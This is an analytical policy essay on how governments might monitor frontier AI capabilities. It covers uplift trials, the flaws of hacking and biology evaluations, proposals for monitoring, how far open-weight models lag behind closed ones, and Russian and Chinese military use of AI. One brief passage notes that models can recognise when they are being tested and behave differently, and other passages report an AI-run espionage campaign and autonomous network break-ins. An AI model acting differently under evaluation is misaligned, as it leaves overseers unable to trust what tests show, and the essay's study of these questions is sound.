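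The other trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without a language model between June and August 2025. The participants attempted a series of tasks that stood in for a procedure used in virus research. Of those with a model, 5.2% finished the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Neither that difference nor any difference on the individual tasks was statistically significant.

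Models may have helped so much with the computer tasks and so little at the bench because laboratory work depends on practical skill. A novice can get instructions from a model, but the model can't steady the novice's hands or detect a mistake that the novice doesn't describe.

The laboratory result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the percentages represent only about four people who finished with a model and five who finished without one. With so few finishers, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, and newer models are much more capable.

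Both trials tested novices, who may not pose the greatest risk. Someone with years of laboratory training already has the practical skills the novices lacked, and might need a model only for one or two difficult problems. A trial of people with that training would be more informative about serious attackers, but harder to run safely.

### How tests mislead

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't give it enough help. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, had the models try to break into a live network. At first only Claude Mythos finished, but adding a cheap harness, the software around a model that helps it do a task, then closed the gap. The original ranking had therefore partly measured which models could manage without good supporting software. Booz Allen concludes that testing a model in isolation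 "materially understates the risk". It may have an interest in saying so, because it sells cyber services and recommends that the United States speed up its work on AI for attack and defence. Even so, the change in its ranking is fairly strong evidence that testing without a good harness can underestimate a model.

A test that a model fails is weaker evidence about its abilities than one it passes. Breaking into a network shows that the model can break into that one, but when a model fails, the testers may have used a poor harness or stopped too early. Someone more patient may succeed with the same model a month later.

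Tests also become too easy. Once every new model gets nearly every question right, evaluators can no longer tell from the scores which model is more dangerous or how fast the models are improving. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed individual questions and found that many no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks, so an average over all the questions would hide much of the progress.

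It is surprisingly difficult to judge in advance which tasks will be hard for a model. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, in challenges that it sorts into four levels. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

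GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. These differences may be due to chance, but testers who stop testing a model after it fails the easy challenges could miss a real ability. The scores of zero at the top level also show that the models still have limits on real software, despite what they did to Zero Energy.

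If test questions leak, a model may see the answers in training and score too high. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private for this reason. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

### When a warning is probably false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time for dangerous and harmless models alike. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 flagged models, only 45 are dangerous, or about one in three:

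(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A model that passes the test is much less likely to be dangerous. Of the 860 that pass, five are dangerous, or about one in 170. But each of those five could do serious damage if officials treat passing as proof of safety.

A second test helps. If it is just as accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 81% of the models that fail both will be dangerous. Two tests that use the same weak harness would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

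A government can also reduce false alarms by testing only the few most capable models instead of every chatbot on the market. If half of all new frontier models can break into a secured network, then 90% of the ones that the same test flags really are dangerous.

The accuracy of a real test can't be summed up in one figure. In hacking tests, false alarms mostly happen when the simulated network is easier to break into than the real networks it represents, and missed dangers happen when testers don't try hard enough. The US government's own hacking benchmark is classified, so outsiders can't estimate either kind of error for it. How much the errors matter depends on what officials do with the result. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to another week of testing, but if it keeps a harmless model off the market, the company and its customers could lose a great deal.

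## The argument that governments must see what frontier models can do

Testing a frontier model takes skilled staff, a lot of computing and usually the company's cooperation. A government could avoid all that by reading what the company publishes. The case for looking anyway has four premises:

1. Abilities that matter for national security now arise inside private companies.
2. Governments cannot learn of those abilities well enough from publications and company statements.
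3. Governments that learn early can act, by patching systems, warning allies or adjusting defences.
4. Governments can keep the costs in secrecy and state power tolerable.

If all four are true, governments should monitor frontier models. Licensing them would need a further argument that officials make better decisions about releases than companies do. The case for monitoring covers only what general-purpose models can do, such as hacking or giving advice on biology.

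Premise 3 depends on how far adversaries lag behind, and premise 4 depends on what officials do with the information. People who think monitoring is unnecessary or aimed at the wrong thing mostly dispute premises 1 and 2.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence for premise 1. In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own to give the model only to selected organisations, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no government could have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that the Trump administration showed interest in clamping down on AI risks after other companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

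The government might have been able to learn sooner what Mythos Preview could do. The Commerce Department already had an agreement for early access to Anthropic's models, so its testers may have seen the model without anyone senior taking notice.

### What Whittlestone and Clark proposed

The best-known version of the argument predates these models. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) worried about facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software, which had spread before governments understood them. Officials usually learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to collect figures continuously, as they do for inflation. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he was proposing that governments monitor his own industry.

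The paper distinguishes measurement, which reduces uncertainty about one question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to reveal changes. For example, a single test might show that AI can find flaws in software. Repeated tests might show that offensive tools are improving faster than defensive ones, which would be a reason to spend more on defence.

Officials would measure how systems already on the market behave, including whether they work equally well for everyone. This would follow the example of a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than 100 facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Officials would also measure what researchers will soon be able to build. They could follow scores on standard tests, count papers in each field, and estimate the computing power, data and money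 behind new systems. In security, they might track software that recognises a pedestrian from one camera to the next, or that attacks other software by itself.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to choose the questions and own the main databases, while universities and companies did some of the technical work. Doing the core work in-house would train civil servants who could advise other departments. The cheapest version would expand funding for teams already doing similar work, and the most ambitious would create a new department. They warned that a measurement body could easily fail by producing information that no decision-maker had asked for. If Commerce Department testers did see Mythos Preview early, a similar failure may have occurred.

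To avoid that, they recommended starting small and suggested eight pilot projects. Officials could find out which groups are missing from training data, compare countries' research, run competitions to find flaws in widely used systems, or pay for better tests in commercially important fields. They could also track which jobs AI is changing, record cases of harm, count AI systems in each industry, and work out who controls the talent, data and computing power.

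According to the paper, monitoring could help governments check whether products obey the law, publish rankings that push companies to improve, direct research money to neglected problems, and get early warning of risks. Only early warning is central to the national security argument. Of the pilots, only the competitions would directly test what AI could do to other systems.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark say they do not want governments to have more access to a company's products than ordinary customers have. Under that rule, officials could not have tested Mythos Preview, because ordinary customers couldn't buy it. The paper does allow for companies to share confidential information about emerging threats, but it doesn't develop the idea.

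Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without monitoring, new products would catch policymakers by surprise, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. The events of 2026 look a bit like that. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes someone from the national security world as saying, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Executive Order 14409 came about two months after the model was announced. But Britain and the United States had testing institutes by then, so this was not a fair test of their prediction.

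### From public statistics to private access

By 2023, companies were publishing less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, it withheld the model's size, the computing power used to train it and how it had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of how the British government could monitor AI, uses this to illustrate the danger of relying on what companies choose to disclose.

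The institute also looked at outside groups already tracking AI and found gaps in all of their work. Annual reports went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's database of large models depended on what developers published, so it missed unreleased ones. A public database of AI accidents relied heavily on news stories, which cover dramatic failures more than common minor ones.

A government can fill some of these gaps because it can promise confidentiality or, if necessary, compel disclosure. The institute suggested standard reports on training data and computing power, and asked that companies tell the government when they begin a large training run. A central body would deal with the developers of general-purpose models, so that health, finance and transport regulators wouldn't each send them different demands. But British disclosure powers mostly don't apply abroad, and foreign companies build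 many of the most capable models.

Governments later set up testing bodies with a narrower focus than either proposal but much closer access to models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre concentrate on dangerous abilities and have little involvement in pilots on jobs or missing data. They can test some models before customers get them, which goes well beyond what Whittlestone and Clark wanted. In the United States this access is voluntary, so it also falls short of the compulsory disclosure that the Ada Lovelace Institute considered. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, though Just Security notes that neither state can halt a release.

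A third proposal came closer to the American arrangement. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) recommended a voluntary programme in which companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would share test results and might let a government body use their models shortly before release. It also recommended requiring companies to report large training runs.

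### Why companies hide results, and why they show them

Companies have good commercial reasons to say little about their models. A detailed account of how a model works helps competitors copy it. Reporting an accident can damage a company's reputation or lead to a fine, and the Ada Lovelace Institute lists both fears among the reasons companies under-report incidents. Even a company that wants to warn its competitors about a danger may worry that doing so would break competition law.

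Badly designed rules can make this worse. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan point out that a law applying only to models with dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. If it tests the model and finds the ability, the law will impose safeguards and delays that cost $200 million. If it doesn't test and the ability is there, there is a 5% chance of a disaster for which it would have to pay $1 billion. Testing has an expected cost of 0.1 × $200 million, or $20 million. Not testing has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.05 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so the company is better off not testing. But if the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, the expected cost of not testing to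 society as a whole is $50 million, and the public would want the company to test. A law that imposed the same duties on every large developer, whatever its tests found, would remove this incentive not to test.

Companies sometimes have reasons to let officials examine their models. If a government has examined a model and raised no objection, the company can share some of the blame with it when something goes wrong. A favourable result may also reassure a hospital or bank considering the model. A company that explains the technology to officials can influence the rules they write, especially if they have few other experts to ask.

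A company may even exaggerate a danger, since a model described as too dangerous to sell also sounds very capable. Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of this with Mythos Preview. Company statements can therefore mislead in either direction, and a government that assumed every company was hiding something would also misjudge the danger. This is a fairly strong argument for independent testing, though it doesn't show that a government has to do it.

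### Can officials understand what they see?

The economist Bronwyn Howell doubts that officials can keep up. In *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?* (2024), she points out that regulated companies always know more than the people overseeing them, and that with AI even the developers are still discovering what they have made. She borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. The EU's AI Act, which mentions "risk" 767 times, and the 2023 US executive order on AI both assume that developers already know what the risks are, so monitors can end up checking paperwork about dangers that nobody understands.

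Howell was writing about rules for companies that use AI, and her criticism applies less well to people who test models directly. AISI did not expect any model to solve Zero Energy so soon. It was wrong about what the models could do, as Howell would expect, but it found this out by testing them. The testing reduced its uncertainty about one important ability, though not about abilities that nobody had thought to test.

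She also warns that governments will struggle to hire enough people with the right skills, because AI companies want the same people. Ball, who is generally sceptical of government regulators, concedes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. This is more convincing from a critic than from the institutes themselves, although salaries at AI companies could still draw those staff away.

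Her question about who monitors the monitors is harder to answer. Other researchers can repeat a testing body's tests and find its mistakes if it publishes its methods, but not if the tests are classified.

### Preparing for attacks instead of watching models

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should worry less about who has powerful models and more about how well society copes when people misuse them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so attempts to keep them from bad actors will fail. They recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from attacks and recovering quickly. For example, a hospital that installs security updates promptly is safer whichever model an attacker uses.

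In biology, too, a would-be attacker with a helpful model still has to obtain materials, use equipment and acquire practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, without first finding out what the latest model can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people exaggerate how new these hacking abilities are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they note that automated tools have been finding software flaws far faster than people for years. The tools were freely available, and defenders learned to use them. On Zero Energy, however, OpenAI's models planned an attack and carried it through a secured network, which flaw-finding tools don't do. Experience with the older tools is therefore less reassuring than it was when the essay appeared in 2026, a few months before those results.

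This is mostly an argument against restricting models, and much less against monitoring them. The two authors support early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and compulsory reporting of accidents. They also describe voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure that could give defenders more time.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on controlling models may draw money and political attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. If a government can pay for either ten more testers or security updates for a hundred hospitals, the updates might be the better choice. Monitoring is worth the money only if it changes what defenders do. Toner suggests in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the newest models can help defenders know what to prepare for by showing what bad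 actors will soon be able to do. On that view, monitoring is part of resilience, but its value depends on how much time defenders have to prepare.

### Rules for what people do with AI

Others argue that governments should regulate how models are used rather than the models themselves. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, whatever software the criminal uses. If governments enforce those laws, developers can experiment freely and officials don't have to guess which abilities will be dangerous.

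Ball thinks this would leave too much to the police. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, investigators would have to pursue each case, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000. Threats of prosecution also do little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case for the use-based approach. It happened during a security evaluation, so there was no criminal customer to prosecute, and the danger arose before the model was on sale.

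Rules about how AI is used can also be intrusive. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill that would have required companies to assess the impact of AI in important decisions such as hiring. Read literally, it might have made a small business write a risk plan before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. Legislators could write a narrower law, but they would still need to know which uses of AI had become possible.

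Supporters of use-based rules are right that testing a model's abilities doesn't show how people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that there is remarkably little research on how attackers actually use AI. A government that measured only abilities would know which harms were possible but not how often they happened.

### Private inspectors

Ball's own proposal would hand most of the inspection to private organisations. A government commission would license several of them, and each would write its own safety standards. A developer could choose one of these organisations, submit to annual audits and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm caused by a customer who misused its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

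Developers might all choose the most lenient inspector. To discourage this, the commission could withdraw an inspector's licence for negligence, and every company that inspector had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid an inspector with careless clients. But if most of the industry used the same inspector, the commission might hesitate to punish everyone at once.

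Ball prefers this to a single government regulator partly because AI companies could lobby the regulator, as could lawyers, doctors and teachers who want to restrict AI that competes with them. He also argues that governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their own agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, had to enforce the chip export controls with outdated computer systems.

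These reasons to doubt that a government should write the safety rules do not justify keeping it from learning what the models can do. Ball's list of useful safeguards includes giving models to the government for national security testing before release. He also argues that studying frontier models gives the state a "preview" of capabilities that many more people will soon have. Private inspectors might check a company's safeguards very well, but they usually would not know which weaknesses a foreign intelligence service was trying to exploit.

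Ball later became more worried. In May 2026, he and a co-author from the other political party wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency. He has also taken a job at OpenAI, where he is building a team on frontier AI policy, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. OpenAI would benefit from the legal protection in his 2025 proposal, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

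### Watching the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that someone should monitor frontier AI, but think the model is the wrong thing to monitor. Many proposed laws apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, often 10^26 operations. o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024, would almost certainly have fallen below that threshold, but it was better at mathematics and coding than many larger models, partly because it used more computation on each answer.

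It is also hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because developers update models constantly, combine them and connect them to other software. Some dangers don't come from a model. For example, a spy might steal the method for training one, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems.

They would therefore oversee any company whose yearly spending on advanced AI passes a threshold, for example $1 billion. Such a company might have to report regularly on any major new abilities it had found, including in models only its own staff used, and on how it had looked for them. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the whole institution because a change in its practices can suddenly make a safe product risky. A new drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it is made.

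Recent evidence supports the proposal. AISI found that Mythos Preview became more capable without a new release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. A government that examined each model only once, just before release, could have missed the capability gain and been too late for the break-in. The proposal changes what governments should monitor and when, but it doesn't weaken the case for monitoring. Officials would still need to test models, because a company's reports are only as good as its own tests.

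### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of monitoring should be willing to compare what governments find in private with what companies publish. If the two matched for release after release, officials could save money by relying on the companies' reports instead of running their own tests. It would take many releases to be sure, because even if testers had a one in four chance of finding something important and undisclosed in each release, there would be about a 6% chance (0.75^10) that they found nothing in ten. The comparison would also have to allow for the possibility that companies report more honestly because they expect to be checked.

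Howell doesn't say what would persuade her, but the same comparison would be relevant to her argument. If government testers repeatedly found abilities that developers had missed, it would be hard to argue that the testers know too little to be useful.

Ball wants his inspectors to compete with the existing legal system, and suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge them by the number of harmful incidents. If certified companies caused as much harm as similar companies without certificates, the scheme would have failed. He and Ramakrishnan also accept that overseeing a few large companies would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers. The British reports of criminals using cheap open-weight models do not yet prove that this has happened, since those attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses.

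Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and that this will lead to a huge jump in ability. If AI took over most AI research and progress did not speed up much, that would be evidence against the AI Futures Project's view.

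*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, describes what the two camps agree on. Both expected that, until AI reached the level of the best humans, it would mostly be a tool that couldn't work alone for long periods. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 42 hours without human help, which is evidence against that prediction. Both camps also want governments to build the expertise to track AI and help evaluate models, particularly where national security is at stake, and both think rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. So a person can accept the case for monitoring without believing that AI is about to surpass humanity.

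## How much warning frontier models give of what adversaries will have

Learning early what a new American model can do helps a government only if hostile states and criminals get the same ability later. How much later depends on how the ability spreads.

### From a closed model to an army

Most new abilities appear first in a closed model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. Competitors then try to reproduce them. Sometimes they learn how from a published paper or a former employee, and sometimes knowing that the ability is possible is enough. They can also use distillation, in which a company sends the closed model thousands of problems, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Distillation is cheap because the closed model's developer has already paid for the trial and error, but it can't begin until the company has access to the closed model.

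Defenders may also get no lead time. A spy who steals a model's weights has the whole model immediately, possibly before any customer does. A foreign laboratory may make the same discovery first. Some attackers use the closed model itself. Booz Allen recounts that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI, in which the attackers used Anthropic's own model, Claude.

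Once a developer publishes an open-weight model with the ability, a criminal can download it and start using it the same day. An army has more to do before it can use the model, because its engineers may retrain it on military documents, install it on a closed network, connect it to other software and test it, and then the army has to train its staff.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the first closed model that performed as well and counting the days since its release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight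 model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Leaked questions may inflate open-weight models' scores on the public tests.

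The lag in hacking is longer than Raschka's three months. Lee and Barry (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its score matched what the best closed models had achieved six to seven months earlier.

The British government's own tests gave a similar result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, the small simulated company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to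 get the best out of them. A full attempt on the network also cost less with GLM-5.2, about $46 compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

By December the lag had barely changed, but open-weight models had become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate now looks a little too long, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

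If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model could solve a network like Zero Energy between about April and July 2027, counting from the day AISI published its results. The dates would be earlier if counted from the release of the OpenAI models that solved it. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

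### What seven months is worth

Suppose a government sees a model one month before release, and an open-weight model catches up six months after release. Defenders then have seven months to prepare. If officials spend two of those months checking the result and deciding whom to tell, defenders have five.

The table compares this with assumed times for fixing different kinds of equipment. A negative number means that attackers get the ability before the work is finished.

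| Equipment | Months needed | Months to spare, immediate warning | Months to spare, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital office computers | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Hospital scanner that needs its maker's update | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Power station that waits for its yearly shutdown | 12 | −5 | −7 |
| Weapon system that needs new safety tests | 24 | −17 | −19 |

Real repair times vary a lot, but the order is plausible. An office computer can update itself overnight, while a missile's software update needs to be tested for faults before it is installed.

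Only one of the seven months of warning comes from the government's early access. Anyone who follows AI news gets the other six, provided the company describes its model accurately. Early access is more useful either if officials see the model long before release, since a developer may have used it internally for months, or if government testers find something the company missed.

Seven months is enough time to replace old computers, separate a scanner from the rest of the network or hire someone to install updates. But a hospital still won't know which flaws attackers will use, and it has much less time to act once a software maker publishes a fix. The makers of the Firefox browser, for example, publish changes to its code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working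 attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to click once. Users can't install an update before it is released, but early warning could persuade a software maker to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

The warning also helps only organisations that act on it, and a company that has left a flaw open for three years won't necessarily fix it if given another seven months. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that most criminals don't need AI to discover new flaws, because years-old flaws still keep them "well fed".

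Some commentators, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, think the waiting period is already too short to matter. Uren was writing in June, the same week that cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren is right that no government can keep these abilities from attackers for long. But a few months is enough to fix many office computers, and the agencies assume in their advice that organisations still have time to act.

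### Russia needs less than the frontier

Russia does not compete to build frontier models. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, its developers instead adapt published models and install them on closed local systems, which avoids both sanctions and the cost of training. The models they adapt are Llama from the American company Meta, Mistral from France, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

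An American official who forecast that Russian officers would have each new ability about six months after frontier companies would have been wrong. The Russian military rates its own technology on a scale from 1, a basic idea, to 9, a system proven in use. It rates its image-interpretation software at 6 to 9, but its text-processing software at only 1 to 3. Good open-weight language models have been available for years, so access to a model was not the main obstacle. CSIS blames a shortage of certified software and organisational barriers, among other things.

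Drone guidance, the AI that matters most on the battlefield in Ukraine, does not need a frontier model. One of Russia's most effective programs is Glaz/Groza, whose developer is unknown. A drone pilot marks a target with one click, and the software sends the coordinates to a tablet that calculates how to aim the artillery. The time from spotting a target to hitting it has fallen from hours to minutes. Testers at an American AI company would not have predicted any of these developments.

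To study Russia's military AI, CSIS followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including some closed groups of engineers, and Bondar checked the findings on drones with Ukrainian soldiers. An operator of the Lancet attack drone mentioned in an interview that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that the Lancet's manufacturer sells for spotting fires and monitoring energy infrastructure. This suggests that the company uses the same software for both purposes, so researchers may be able to learn about a weapon from a civilian product brochure.

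### What China's armed forces are buying

China has its own AI companies near the frontier, so its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), don't have to rely on foreign models, though they did at first. MP-IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications* cites a Reuters report that Chinese researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, built on an early version of Llama.

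The best public evidence of what has happened since comes from procurement records. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents in six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. BusinessWorld (2025) reported that Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from 2025 and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, according to the Taipei Times (2025). CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes further requests involving models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others.

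These purchases can come soon after a model's release. When DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, the model was 130 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA had adopted DeepSeek's models by early 2025, probably including for intelligence work. If adoption took three months, the capability reached the Chinese military a little over seven months after it first appeared in a closed American model.

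Public tenders give a fair idea of a military's priorities. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds that the PLA was building prototypes, buying on short timelines and looking for advanced American-designed chips. But what a unit requests may be quite different from what it gets or uses in a war, and the most secret projects presumably don't appear on a public procurement site.

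### What monitoring at home can't see

Testing American models gives the US government little information about a Chinese laboratory that is ahead in some ability, or a state project that publishes nothing. Governments have three main ways to find out more.

Governments can test foreign models after release. These tests show the minimum a foreign developer can do, since it may keep a better model for itself or its government. Moonshot was running Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers about a month before outsiders could download it, and must have had it for some time before that.

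Counting an adversary's chips can give a rough upper limit on the computation it has for training models. A secret laboratory with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days if it used 40% of that capacity. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore take it more than nine months. But a laboratory that distils another company's model needs less computation for the same ability, and one that rents chips abroad has more than officials would find by counting those in its own country. Chips also move through unlikely buyers, such as the Indian firms, including drug makers, that according to Bondar shipped Russia advanced servers with about $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components.

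Intelligence services can look for what lies between these limits by intercepting messages, recruiting employees and reading purchase records. The White House's June memorandum already makes this work a priority. But spies can discover that a project exists without learning how well its model works. Testers who know what frontier models can do can help them judge what a stolen document means.

American officials have published some of their tests of Chinese models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. This finding and AISI's less reassuring one, that the same model lagged by four to seven months, can both be true, because closed models improved so much in the spring of 2026 that a model a few months behind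 was much worse. Defenders need to know the lag in months because it shows how soon open-weight models will match what the best closed models can do now.

The British and American tests mostly measured ability. SaferAI, a nonprofit, also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse dangerous requests. The model refused none of the evaluation's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals would not have stopped a determined user of an open-weight model anyway.

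The Commerce Department promotes American business, which is a reasonable objection to letting it grade Chinese models. When the centre published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominated. His use of the evaluation doesn't make the measurements wrong, and GLM-5.2 also trailed the leading closed models in the British tests. But a department that wants foreign customers to buy American has a reason to stress the size of a gap and say less about how fast it is closing. Outside researchers can check its evaluations of open-weight models by downloading the same weights.

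### When early sight buys time

Seeing frontier capabilities early is most useful against criminals and weaker states that depend on published models for hacking. They usually have to wait several months for those models to catch up, and many of their potential victims can use that time to prepare. The delay may be similar in biology, where SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind closed models. A company that sells synthetic DNA could update its screening software in that time, though a legislature would struggle to make screening compulsory that quickly.

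Testing frontier models gives little or no warning if a spy steals the weights, an attacker misuses the closed model, or a Chinese laboratory reaches a capability first. It also gives almost no indication of when an enemy will field a better drone. A captured circuit board is more informative about that than a test of the newest language model.

Power stations and weapons are harder to protect because their owners may need to start work before any model has the dangerous ability. They need a forecast, which a government can make only if it has repeatedly measured both the frontier and the models behind it. The British figures are a start. If a utility's engineers know that closed models have just become able to take over a secured network, and that open-weight models have recently been four to ten months behind, they can plan for an attacker to have that ability before their next yearly shutdown.

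## Reporting laws, testing institutes and outside evaluators

The companies that build frontier models control most of the evidence a government needs for such forecasts. Officials can order the companies to report, ask them for a model to test, or read what outside evaluators publish.

### The 2023 order

The United States tried compulsory reporting first. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company building or planning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). The threshold was only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA (Federal Register, 2023). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could perform 10^20 operations a second,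 enough to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity.

The order required companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. The order named several dangers to report on, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. Officials received the companies' own test results, which did not show whether the tests were any good.

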